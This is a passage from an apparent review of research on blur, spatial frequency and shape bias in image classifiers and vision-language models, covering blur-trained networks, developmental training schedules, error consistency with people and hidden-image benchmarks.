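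Doshi and colleagues also tested how DINOv2 solves the task by preventing the patches in a single layer from using information more than one or two patches away. In the middle layers, this sharply lowered the score. Blocking the nearby patches instead had almost no effect. The model evidently relates distant parts of the picture to each other, which BagNets can't do.

The anagrams answer Kimchi's objection to Navon's figures because they test the relation between parts, and by this measure some newer models do recognise wholes. Shape bias correlates only moderately with the anagram score (0.64 across the models), and methods that greatly increase shape bias barely changed that score. However, because both pictures in each pair are sharp, a model could recognise the arrangement from fine edges and still fail when blur removes them.

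### Low frequencies and resistance to attack

Many researchers have become interested in spatial frequency because of adversarial attacks. An attacker calculates a small change to each pixel that people can hardly see but that makes a network give the wrong answer. Networks that resist such attacks tend to rely more on low frequencies, which suggests that this reliance might make networks robust in general.

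The best evidence for a link comes from Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. They trained one network to classify small grey photographs and to respond similarly to pictures that produced similar activity in the visual cortex of mice. An attack had to change pixels by an average of 3.1 brightness levels out of 255 to fool this network, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary network.

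Li and colleagues then tested both networks on hybrid images, like those of Oliva and Schyns. They raised the frequency at which the coarse picture gave way to the fine one until the network's answers matched each picture equally often. This happened at about 8.4 cycles per image for the ordinary network and about 5.9 for the one matched to mice, so the second network needed less of the coarse picture to classify the image by it. Publicly available networks trained to resist attacks or common corruptions showed the same shift. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that units in robust networks prefer frequencies closer to those preferred by cells in the visual cortex of macaques.

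Li and colleagues also put a fixed blur of σ = 1.5 in front of a network before training it, and the network became more robust to both attacks and corruptions. This experiment is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but it used photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels. The pattern was weaker on full-size ImageNet photographs. Two networks trained to resist attacks favoured coarse pictures but did worse than an ordinary network on ImageNet-C, perhaps because they were also less accurate on clean photographs. Too much blur in front of a network reduced its robustness again.

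In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether reliance on particular spatial frequencies makes networks robust to adversarial attacks or only correlates with robustness. They started with networks that were each trained to match human brain activity in one of seven visual areas. Networks matched to later areas resisted attacks better. To measure frequency reliance, they broke successful attacks down into their spatial frequencies, assuming that an attack that can change an image only by a limited amount concentrates on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive.

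Robustness correlated strongly with reliance on 28 to 56 cycles per image, the human band in the masking experiment (rank correlation 0.98), and with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles (0.87). The correlation was negative for the finest detail, from 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81), but also for 7 to 14 cycles (−0.67), so relying on lower frequencies did not always go with greater robustness. The measure of reliance comes from attacks on the same networks, so it isn't independent of the robustness it is supposed to explain.

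The researchers then trained new networks to rely on particular frequency bands. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training photographs with versions in which only the chosen band was intact. In the other bands, they kept the strength of each wave pattern but randomised its position, so that the patterns no longer lined up to form edges. Steering networks towards the human band didn't make them more robust, and sometimes made them less so. Steering them towards low frequencies made them modestly more robust, but far less than one would expect given that it shifted their reliance much more than matching brain activity had.

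Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency reliance is probably a by-product of learning more human-like responses and not the main reason for the robustness. That seems right for adversarial attacks, but blur is a simpler case. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, so a network that relies less on them should be less affected, provided that it can recognise objects from what remains.

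### Spectral bias is about functions

Papers on this subject also refer to "spectral bias", the tendency of neural networks to learn low-frequency functions first. This does not mean that networks learn the coarse content of images first, though the two ideas are easily confused. Wolff and colleagues, for example, cite a 2019 paper on spectral bias by Rahaman and colleagues as showing that networks learn to use low image frequencies before high ones. Shao and colleagues use the term for a preference for particular image frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues also cite the 2019 paper, but correctly describe the bias as one towards low-frequency functions.

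A network is a function from images to scores. The frequency of that function describes how quickly the scores rise and fall as one image gradually changes into another, whereas spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across a single image. The two are independent. For example, a very simple classifier could add up the brightness of the white squares of a one-pixel chessboard pattern and subtract that of the black squares. Its score rises in a straight line as the contrast of a chessboard in the image increases, so the function is as smooth as possible. But the score depends entirely on the finest detail an image can hold, so even a light blur would make the classifier fail.

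The second classifier takes the average brightness b of the image, between 0 and 1, and returns sin(100b). Blur leaves the average unchanged, so no amount of blur changes the score. But the score rises and falls about 16 times as the image brightens from black to white. Spectral bias would therefore make this classifier harder to learn than the first, even though it uses no high spatial frequencies and the first uses only those.

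## Training networks on blurred images

Newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) write in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* that a three-month-old's sensitivity to contrast is about a fiftieth of an adult's. Acuity, the ability to see fine detail, nears the adult level between six and twelve months and keeps improving until about the age of three. Several groups have suggested that early blur is useful because it forces infants to learn to recognise things from their coarse structure, though it may only be a side effect of an immature eye and brain. Classifiers usually train on sharp photographs from the first epoch, so researchers have tested whether adding blur makes them more like people.

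### Children treated late for cataracts

Some children are born blind from cataracts and have surgery only years later. Their acuity improves immediately, but they often have lasting trouble with faces, especially judging how the features are arranged. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period, an early stage when the brain needs certain input to develop normally. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) proposed a simpler explanation, that these children are harmed by skipping the blurred vision newborns start with. The visual system keeps maturing during blindness, so a child's first sight after surgery is much sharper than a newborn's.

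Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, list other difficulties that fit the proposal. People who gained sight late are worse at completing shapes, judging overall motion and recognising objects in pictures without colour. Vogelsang and colleagues acknowledge that missed critical periods could also explain these difficulties. If the magnocellular pathway needs blurred input to develop, late-sighted people should also be poor at detecting rapid changes. However, this ability survives early blindness better than spatial vision does, which doesn't fit the proposal well.

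Nobody can ethically control how sharply a baby sees, so the 2018 team trained a convolutional network to recognise faces. The National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018) describes three versions of the training. The network did best when blurred faces came first and sharp ones later, worse when the order was reversed, and worst with sharp faces alone. Blurred faces also made the network's first filters respond to larger areas of the picture, even after the switch to sharp faces. Pawan Sinha, the senior researcher, warned against treating such networks as stand-ins for human vision. The simulation shows that early blur could have a lasting benefit, but not that its absence caused the children's difficulties. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) found no advantage in starting with blurred images in their own simulations, and concluded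 that artificial networks do not support the hypothesis.

### Blurred and sharp photographs together

People continue to see blur after infancy, so Jang and Tong mixed blurred and sharp photographs throughout training. They trained three versions of each of eight convolutional architectures, including AlexNet and ResNet-101, from scratch on greyscale ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide.

The first version trained only on sharp photographs. Jang and Tong based the blur levels for the second, "weak-blur" version on measurements of how out of focus things are just before people look at them, taken while people walked around, ordered coffee or made a sandwich. About 69% of its training photographs were sharp, and fewer than 1% had a blur of σ = 4 pixels or more. The "strong-blur" version trained on equal proportions of photographs with σ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, to imitate the loss of detail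 away from the centre of gaze. A blur of σ = 8 halves the amplitude at about 5 cycles per image, so these networks had to learn to recognise some objects from very little detail.

Networks trained on more blur had units tuned to lower spatial frequencies. Strong blur raised shape bias above 0.60, still well short of people's. Weak blur raised it only slightly, but in all 16 categories. On ImageNet-C, blur training significantly improved accuracy for 14 of 19 corruptions. Strong blur helped with every type of blur and pixel noise and with JPEG compression, but not with fog, frost, snow or reduced contrast.

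The gains on noise are surprising, because Geirhos and colleagues had found that training on one distortion rarely helps with another. Random pixel noise is about equally strong at all frequencies, while photographs are weakest at high ones, so noise obscures fine detail first. A network that relies on coarser structure should therefore lose less accuracy. Fog and low contrast weaken coarse structure too, which is probably why relying on low frequencies didn't help with them.

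Jang and Tong also compared the networks with brain recordings. For each pair of pictures, they measured how similar the two patterns of activity were in a brain area and in a layer of the network, then tested whether the same pairs were similar in both. Across all the sharp, coarse-only and fine-only pictures combined, both kinds of blur-trained network matched the human visual cortex better than the standard networks did. For macaques shown only sharp pictures, strong-blur networks predicted the responses of cells in the first two visual areas better than standard networks did, but had no advantage in the two later areas, which contribute more directly to recognising objects.

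On the model-vs-human benchmark, the blur-trained networks were more accurate and their errors agreed more with people's, though Wolff and colleagues argue that human-like errors don't require retraining. The same training also tended to raise shape bias and accuracy on ImageNet-C in three vision transformers, so the benefits aren't limited to convolutional networks.

### Accuracy on sharp photographs

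A network has limited capacity, so learning to recognise blurred photographs could make it worse at sharp ones. Jang and Tong say the downsides are minimal and recommend blur as a standard part of training for most applications. In 2016, Vasiljevic and colleagues gave VGG-16 three extra epochs of training with blur, which made it only 0.3 points worse on sharp photographs.

The cost was much larger for Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*. They trained MobileNet, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. One version used only sharp photographs. The other started with very coarse photographs and added more detailed ones in stages, but kept some of the coarser ones in the mixture. These were the accuracies, in percent, with the frequency limits converted to cycles per image:

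| Test photographs keep detail up to | Trained on sharp photographs | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cycles | 0 | 32 |
| 18 cycles | 21 | 48 |
| 30 cycles | 36 | 50 |
| 48 cycles | 48 | 51 |
| No limit | 60 | 51 |

After training on the mixture, removing spatial frequencies above 18 cycles had almost no effect, but accuracy on sharp photographs was nine points lower. The training schedule may explain part of this loss, because sharp photographs appeared only in the last stage and made up only half of it. VGG-16, by contrast, had finished its ordinary training on sharp photographs before it received any blurred ones.

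Avberšek and colleagues also showed filtered photographs from ten of the categories to 28 people for 150 milliseconds each. At the coarsest level, people were nearly three times as accurate as the network trained on sharp photographs, but about ten points less accurate than the one trained on the mixture.

### Combining coarse and fine scales

A network can match people's accuracy on blurred photographs without recognising objects the way people do. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) tested this with versions of AlexNet trained on colour photographs from the same 16 categories as the earlier blur tests. One version trained on sharp photographs, one on photographs blurred at σ = 4, and one on an equal mixture of the two. A fourth started with photographs blurred at σ = 4, and the blur decreased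 by one pixel every ten epochs, so the last 20 epochs used only sharp photographs. For comparison, 170 people classified the test photographs online.

The network trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp photographs came close to people's accuracy over a wide range of blur. The network that moved from blurred to sharp photographs during training was barely better than the one trained on sharp photographs alone. But even the mixture raised shape bias only slightly. Jang and Tong probably got a larger increase because they blurred four-fifths of their photographs, with σ up to 8, whereas only half the photographs in this mixture were blurred, at σ = 4.

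Two further tests showed differences between people and networks that blur training didn't remove. In the first, Yoshihara and colleagues subtracted a copy of each photograph blurred at σ = 2 from one blurred at σ = 1, which leaves only a band of fine detail. People still recognised many of these pictures, but the networks did poorly. The second test used photographs divided into square tiles, with every other tile greyed out. In earlier experiments this had hardly affected people, who can use the overall arrangement of the remaining tiles, but it greatly reduced the accuracy of all the networks, including those trained with blur.

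The networks' internal responses suggest why. Training on the mixture made the responses to the sharp and blurred versions of a photograph more similar in every layer. The two versions share only fairly coarse features, because the blurred one contains nothing else. Training therefore did not require the network to learn that a fine outline and a coarse blob can show the same object. When Yoshihara and colleagues gave it fine-only and coarse-only versions of the same photograph, its responses had little in common. In people, brain scans show separate responses to fine and coarse pictures in the first visual area, but in higher areas the responses group by category. Blur training did not produce a similar grouping in the network.

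Tolerance of blur also transferred poorly between categories. When Yoshihara and colleagues left one category's blurred photographs out of the training mixture, the network recognised only 19% of them in the test, compared with 78% of blurred photographs from the other categories. When they left out the blurred photographs of eight categories, accuracy on those eight fell to 5%, about the level of guessing. It therefore makes sense to train such a classifier on blurred examples of every category that matters.

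### A training schedule from birth to age 25

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the development of contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity as well as acuity. They collected measurements of all three from birth to age 25, fitted a smooth curve to each, and used the curves to degrade training photographs according to the network's simulated age. They called this method a developmental visual diet (DVD).

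Acuity sets the width, σ, of a Gaussian blur. Someone with 20/600 vision must stand 20 feet from something that a person with normal vision can make out at 600 feet. Lu and colleagues represent 20/600 vision with a σ of 4% of the image width, or 9 pixels in a 224-pixel image, and normal 20/20 vision with a σ of 0.3 pixels. To represent colour vision, they take a weighted average of the grey and colour versions of the photograph, and shift the weight from grey at birth to full colour in adulthood.

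To represent contrast sensitivity, the program breaks the photograph down into wave patterns and deletes those whose power is below a threshold:

T = β × P × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest pattern in the photograph, t is the simulated age in months, and C is the contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ is the age after which the threshold starts to fall faster. If β is 0.0001, a newborn with C = 0 loses every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. Once C reaches 0.5, the threshold is half as high, or lower if the simulated age has passed λ.

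The three main variants differ mostly in how much simulated age each epoch adds. An epoch represents one month in DVD-S, two in DVD-B and four in DVD-P, so they reach a simulated age of 25 years after 300, 150 and 75 epochs, respectively. Lu and colleagues chose these variants from many settings. Across those settings, a stronger shape bias tended to come with lower accuracy.

They then trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, it had a shape bias of 0.34 and classified 63.0% of sharp photographs correctly. DVD-P raised the shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%, so early degradation need not reduce accuracy on sharp photographs. DVD-B raised the shape bias further, to 0.83, but lowered accuracy to about 58.7%. DVD-S, which favours shape over accuracy, reached a shape bias of 0.90, compared with about 0.96 for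 adults.

Lu and colleagues also trained networks on each part of the DVD-B schedule separately. Acuity alone gave a shape bias of 0.41, acuity with colour gave 0.44, and contrast alone gave 0.73, which is close to the 0.85 of the full schedule in this comparison. Gaussian blur was therefore not the main cause of the stronger shape bias. Lu and colleagues suggest that deleting weak patterns leaves mainly shape, because strong coarse patterns carry an object's overall structure and weak ones add little beyond texture.

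The contrast step also removes fine detail, however, because fine patterns usually have the least power and so make up most of what falls below the threshold. Contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, so this step affects more of the training. The comparison shows that imitating infants' acuity has a small effect, but removing fine detail in other ways could still matter a lot. The comparison also used only one trained network per condition.

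Acuity matters more for tolerance of blur. Alone, it improved accuracy on defocused and motion-blurred photographs but hardly helped with noise or bad weather. Contrast alone helped with most corruptions, and the full schedule helped the most. When Lu and colleagues blurred photographs of objects and faces in steps, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply, while DVD-B's declined gradually, roughly matching that of 20 people. Under severe blur, noise and bad weather, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network.

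### Shapes hidden in scenes

Because a high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network can recognise an overall shape, Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a set of 6,874 pictures of scenes such as forests, markets and medieval villages. The contents of each scene are arranged to form one of 16 shapes, such as a cat, a guitar or a teapot. As with Navon's letters, the large shape is independent of the things that make it up.

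Shape recall is the percentage of pictures for which a model names the hidden shape, and scene recall is the percentage for which it names the setting. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape recall of 9%. The version trained on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings reached only 14%, although it has a high shape bias. DVD-P, trained on ImageNet, reached 16%, and DVD-S reached 36%. DVD-S also had a lower scene recall, at 20% compared with about 60% for most other models.

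DVD-S also did better than three chatbots, the best of which, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a shape recall of 21%. This is weak evidence about what the chatbots could recognise, because they were told to act as an ImageNet classifier and pick one label from a list of 1,000. The prompt didn't mention a hidden shape, so naming the scene was a reasonable response. The chatbots also date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

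### Does the order matter?

Researchers disagree about whether it helps to train networks on blurred images before sharp ones. They have measured different outcomes, and some of the disagreement disappears when the results for each outcome are compared separately.

The evidence mostly favours keeping blurred pictures in the training to the end if the network has to recognise blurred objects. Avberšek and colleagues also trained a network that moved from coarse to sharp photographs without keeping any of the earlier ones. Its accuracy on the coarsest photographs fell to 0% as soon as it moved to the next stage. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because ordinary training does nothing to preserve what the network needed for earlier pictures. Yoshihara and colleagues doubled the length of their blurred-to-sharp training and tried several learning rates, which control how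 much the weights change at each step, but neither change improved tolerance of blur.

Faces may be an exception. In Jang and Tong's *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence* (2021), training on blurred and then sharp images produced lasting tolerance of blur for faces but not for objects. Yoshihara and colleagues suggest that this is because coarse information is enough to tell faces apart accurately, whereas recognizing objects tends to work best with fine detail. A network trained on faces would then be less likely to lose its coarse features when the images become sharp. This would reconcile Vogelsang and colleagues' 2018 result with the failures on objects, but it doesn't explain why Katzhendler and Weinshall, who also studied face recognition, found no advantage.

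The result for the reversed order in the 2018 experiment is also hard to interpret. That network was trained on blurred faces last, and according to Yoshihara and colleagues it could then recognise only blurred ones. Its poor overall result may therefore be due to ending with blurred faces rather than starting with sharp ones.

DVD-B, the network trained on the developmental diet, tolerated blur even though its schedule ended with sharp photographs, which seems to contradict the results on forgetting. This may be because Lu and colleagues randomly blurred some photographs throughout the training of all their networks, as part of the usual random changes such as flips and rotations, so DVD-B never had a final stage completely free of blur. A version trained without the random blur had a similar shape bias, but that doesn't show whether it would have tolerated blur equally well.

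Training on blurred images first sometimes improves accuracy on sharp photographs. Jinsi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset with blur that fell from σ = 5 to zero over the first 50 epochs. This improved accuracy when the photographs were grey, but not when they were in colour, perhaps because colour gave the network another way to tell categories apart. The benefit was also less apparent when the learning rate changed during training, as it does in many experiments. The network's capacity may matter too. *How does simulating aspects of primate infant visual development inform training* reports better generalisation when the network grew as the resolution, contrast and colour of its training images increased.

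Early degradation seems to have its most lasting effect on shape bias. In their 2025 experiments, Vogelsang and colleagues trained AlexNet for 100 epochs on blurred grey photographs and then for 100 on sharp colour ones. This network kept a stronger shape bias than one trained on sharp colour photographs throughout. Removing the filters least sensitive to colour, fewer than a quarter of those in its first layer, eliminated the difference. Yoshihara and colleagues found only a very small increase in shape bias after training on blurred and then sharp photographs, but they used no blur after the first 40 epochs and their photographs were in colour from the start.

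Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order more directly by training one set of networks on the stages of DVD-B in chronological order and another on the same stages shuffled. After the first 20 months of simulated development, the chronological networks had a clearly stronger shape bias. Since both sets received the same range of degradations, the order must have made a difference. But this comparison measured only shape bias, so it doesn't show whether chronological order also makes a network better at recognising blurred photographs.

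## Blurring images before a trained model sees them

Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images shown to already trained models. Unlike training on blurred images, this leaves a model's weights unchanged. They wanted to find out whether a model deprived of fine detail would make the same mistakes as people, not to raise its accuracy.

Their main model, the vision transformer OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. To classify a picture, the researchers compared it with captions for the 16 categories of the model-vs-human benchmark and chose the category whose caption matched best. The human answers came from the benchmark, whose participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds.

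### Counting shared mistakes

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced error consistency, the benchmark's measure of whether two observers fail on the same pictures. The measure applies Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two judges, to right and wrong answers.

Suppose a person and a model each classify 70 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 49 pictures (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong on about 9 (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58 by chance. Suppose they are actually both right on 55 and both wrong on 15, which makes 70 agreements. Then

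κ = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29

With 74 agreements κ would be 0.38, and with 76 it would be 0.43. Two wrong answers count as an agreement even if they differ, for example if the person calls a dog a cat and the model calls it a bottle.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning for observers of equal accuracy. We would expect a κ of 0.29 if the model copied whether the person was right or wrong on 29% of the pictures and was right or wrong independently of the person on the rest.

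The measure is noisy, however. When Klein and colleagues repeatedly resampled the benchmark's data, people still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them. But the uncertainty was too large to clearly separate any model from those ranked just above and below it, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

### Results for OpenCLIP

The accuracies in this table are averages over the benchmark's 17 sets of distorted or altered pictures:

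| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, no added blur | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred at σ = 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

A blur of σ = 2.5 closed more than half of the gap in error consistency between the model and people. It also raised shape bias and lowered accuracy, both to the human level.

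The change in error consistency is the most informative of the three. Blur erases texture before outlines, so shape bias is almost bound to rise. The shape bias score also excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. As Wolff and colleagues increased the blur, shape bias kept rising, but error consistency peaked and then fell.

Error consistency improved on every type of distortion in the benchmark. Nearly all the other models tested showed the same pattern, including an ordinary ResNet-101. The effect was especially strong for OpenCLIP models that divide the image into 14-pixel patches rather than 32-pixel ones, perhaps because small patches make a model more likely to rely on fine texture. Removing the low frequencies instead of the high ones greatly reduced accuracy and left error consistency low.

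According to Wolff and colleagues, the networks that Jang and Tong trained on blur stayed well below 0.2 on this measure. Those networks had learned from far fewer images than OpenCLIP, so the comparison doesn't show that blurring images at test time works better than blurring them during training. It might still work better, because training on blur teaches a network to cope with missing detail, which can remove mistakes it would otherwise share with people.

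### Why Imagen seemed human-like

Before these experiments, Imagen had the highest error consistency of any model on the benchmark. Imagen is a generative model, trained to produce pictures from text descriptions. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned it into a classifier in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. They added random noise to a test picture and had Imagen reconstruct the picture once for each category, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". Its answer was the category whose reconstruction came closest to the original.

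Imagen had a shape bias of 99%, higher than that of any ordinary classifier, and two other generative models, Stable Diffusion and Parti, scored 93% and 92%. These results seemed relevant to the old question of whether the brain recognises objects by working straight from the image to a category or by using an internal model of how objects produce images. If generative models made human-like mistakes because they were generative, that would be some evidence that the brain uses such an internal model.

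Jaini and colleagues already suspected that low spatial frequencies were involved. Models with a stronger shape bias tended to be more accurate on blurred pictures (a correlation of 0.59). They suggested that the noise used in training had taught the generative models to ignore fine texture. To test this, they trained and tested a ResNet-50 on photographs with similar noise added. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its accuracy on the benchmark fell from 0.56 to 0.43.

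Wolff and colleagues point to a simpler cause, the low resolution of the test pictures. The version of Imagen in these tests accepts only pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, so Jaini and colleagues had shrunk every test picture to that size, which removes any detail finer than 32 cycles per image. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the pictures for OpenCLIP in the same way and enlarged them again, its error consistency rose to 0.35, above Imagen's 0.31, although OpenCLIP doesn't generate pictures. They also got a shape bias of 0.80 from a standard ResNet-101 by blurring its input at σ = 3, without any training on noise.

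This explanation is convincing for error consistency. Stable Diffusion and Parti received larger pictures, of 512 and 256 pixels, and scored only 0.26 and 0.23, no better than OpenCLIP without blur, so being generative evidently didn't give them human-like mistakes. The explanation is less complete for shape bias, because both models had a shape bias above 90% without such severe shrinking, and their training may well have contributed to that.

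### What people see in 200 milliseconds

The eye and early visual processing in the brain weaken fine patterns, especially in a glimpse of 200 milliseconds. Blurring the model's input therefore removes detail that the participants in the laboratory mostly lacked too.

To test this, Wolff and colleagues calculated a contrast sensitivity function for a picture that appears suddenly and lasts 200 milliseconds. They compared it with Gaussian blurs of different widths, weighting the comparison toward low frequencies, which hold most of the energy in natural images. The closest match was a blur of about σ = 2.5, the same width that had given the highest error consistency. When they used the sensitivity function as the filter, error consistency was 0.365, about the same as with the best blur.

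The match is fairly loose. On a scale where sensitivity runs from 0 to 1, the average error of the fit stayed between roughly 0.46 and 0.51 for blurs from 0 to 5 pixels wide, so a blur of 2.5 pixels fit only slightly better than the others. Shrinking the pictures worked nearly as well as blurring them. The results support the idea that the participants lacked fine detail better than they support any particular shape of filter.

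Wolff and colleagues also used a program to search for the best filter. The program adjusted 12,544 numbers, which strengthened or weakened each spatial frequency separately, to make OpenCLIP right and wrong on the same pictures as people. The resulting filter mostly kept low frequencies and reached an error consistency of 0.38. The program used all of the benchmark's pictures, fewer than 12,000, and left none for a separate test, so some of that score may come from fitting chance patterns in the data. But the filter barely did better than a simple blur with one adjustable number, σ, so an inflated score would matter little. The researchers also chose σ = 2.5 using the same pictures, although adjusting a single number leaves much less room for overfitting.

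All these results come from one benchmark with short exposures. People who could look for longer would take in more detail, so the blur that best matched them would probably be weaker. It would also be harder to find, because they would make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those would come from lapses of attention or slips of the hand.

### Accuracy or human-like mistakes

A model that is much more accurate than people can't make all the mistakes they make, which limits how high κ can be. If a person is right on 70 of 100 pictures and a model on 90, they can both be right or both be wrong on at most 80, which gives a κ of 0.41. A model that is right on all 100 has a κ of 0, because it shares no mistakes with the person.

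Wolff and colleagues calculated the best combinations of accuracy and error consistency that a model could achieve on the benchmark. The highest possible error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67. This is well above the error consistency of 0.43 between people, because people make some mistakes that nobody else makes. A model that was right on the pictures most people got right, and wrong on the others, would agree with people better than they agree with one another.

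Blur brought OpenCLIP's accuracy down to the human level, but the loss of accuracy doesn't by itself explain why error consistency improved. Losing accuracy at random would have reduced error consistency. Suppose a person is right on 72 of 100 pictures and a model on 78, and they are both right on 62 and both wrong on 12. Their error consistency (κ) is then 0.31. If the model lost six of its correct answers at random, κ would fall to about 0.27. The mistakes that blur added must therefore have fallen disproportionately on pictures that people also got wrong.

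The most likely explanation is that the model had been using detail that people couldn't use in a brief glimpse, which made it more accurate than they were and its mistakes less like theirs. Blurring the input would have been a bad idea on this benchmark for anyone who only wanted accuracy.

### Pictures hidden at a coarse scale

Removing detail makes a model far more accurate on some pictures. In *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) used an image generator to make 112 ordinary-looking scenes in which the broad pattern of light and dark forms a word or an object. For example, the buildings and shadows of a street might spell "New York". People can see the words and objects when they squint or step back. The researchers used this collection, HC-Bench, to test 11 vision-language models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by asking what was in each picture and whether anything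 was hidden there.

The models found between 0 and 5.4% of the hidden words and objects. Telling them to zoom in or out didn't help, and even when the question named the hidden content, no model scored above 11%. The researchers then shrank the pictures from between 512 and 1,440 pixels on a side to between 32 and 128. The abstract reports an accuracy of over 99% after shrinking. The detailed results range from 91 to 100%, with some of the larger models scoring 100%.

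Shrinking the picture adds no information, so the large version already contained the hidden word. The model was able to read the word, but it failed on the large version because it didn't use the coarse pattern while the fine detail was present. VGG-16 failed in a similar way after training only on heavily blurred photographs, scoring 16% on sharp ones.

The improvement may be smaller than these scores suggest. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 84 of the pictures with a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It recognised 3.6% of the hidden content at full size and, after shrinking, 14 to 30% of the objects and 25 to 57% of the words, depending on the size and the wording of the question. Liu and colleagues scored the answers automatically and sometimes required a specific name, whereas Li and colleagues used human judges and accepted a general category such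 as "face". The original procedure also allowed a follow-up question that named the hidden content. If the researchers asked it about the small pictures too, a model may sometimes have succeeded by agreeing with the suggestion. Both experiments still found a large benefit from shrinking.

Shrinking a picture removes fine detail and also makes the hidden word cover fewer of the model's patches. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, separated these effects using pictures with hidden letters, digits and Chinese characters. When they gave Qwen3-VL-8B the original picture together with three copies, low-pass filtered and shrunk to different degrees, its accuracy rose from 13% to 84%. For the largest characters, accuracy was 77% with both steps, 43% with filtering alone and 32% with shrinking alone, so both effects matter. The best filter strength depended on the size of the hidden characters,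 because a filter strong enough to reveal a large character can erase a small one.

The original picture had to stay in the input. When Tu and colleagues gave the model only the filtered copies, its accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, fell from 70% to 44%. When they gave it the original along with the filtered copies, its accuracy was 71%.

Ten people identified about 99% of the characters hidden in the pictures. They noticed the background first and found the characters by squinting or moving away from the screen. Similarly, people who viewed the hybrid images of Oliva and Schyns noticed one scale and overlooked the other. People therefore did better than the models in this test partly because they can change how they look at a picture when they suspect they are missing something. Asking the models to imagine doing so made almost no difference.

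Newer models still have this weakness. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) gives examples from content moderation of pictures with hidden advertising text that people can read by squinting or shrinking the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra all answered "There is no text in this image." A model trained to read such text transcribed it. The researchers selected these examples from a set of 1,076 pictures, so they don't show how often the models fail.

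## Blur tests of models trained on web-scale data

The first blur tests used networks that had learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs, most of them sharp. OpenCLIP and many other recent models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures collected automatically from the web with little regard for quality. Whether people recognise blurred pictures better than models now depends on the model and the strength of the blur. High scores on blurred pictures have also become harder to interpret.

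### Exposure or generalisation

Researchers originally used blur to test out-of-distribution generalisation, the ability to handle pictures that differ systematically from those in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that blur no longer works as such a test, because the web is full of blurred photographs. A model with a high score on ImageNet-C may have learned from similar examples.

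They offer three pieces of evidence. First, they searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with similar blur, noise and compression. Second, they compared scores on ImageNet-C with scores on LAION-C, a new test with distortions that should be rare on the web. Recent models scored almost the same as one another on ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C, though both tests used the same 16 categories. Third, they calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of pictures by the average and spread of a network's responses to them. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

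This makes the argument plausible but doesn't settle it. The search shows that the collection contains blurred pictures, but not how many. Scores on LAION-C could be lower just because its distortions hide more of each object. The distance depends on the network that supplies the responses, here a CLIP model trained on web pictures. If that model responds similarly to blurred and sharp versions of a photograph, they will count as close, whether or not it learned this from blurred examples. A more decisive experiment would be to train one model on a web collection and another on the same collection without its blurred pictures.

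Exposure to blur during training probably explains a good part of the improvement, since a little training on blur had restored most of VGG-16's lost accuracy. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they further trained a large vision transformer on 336,000 photographs with LAION-C's distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45 to 81% on one distortion and from 51 to 94% on another. They ran this experiment to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be recognisable, but it also shows how much exposure alone can raise accuracy.

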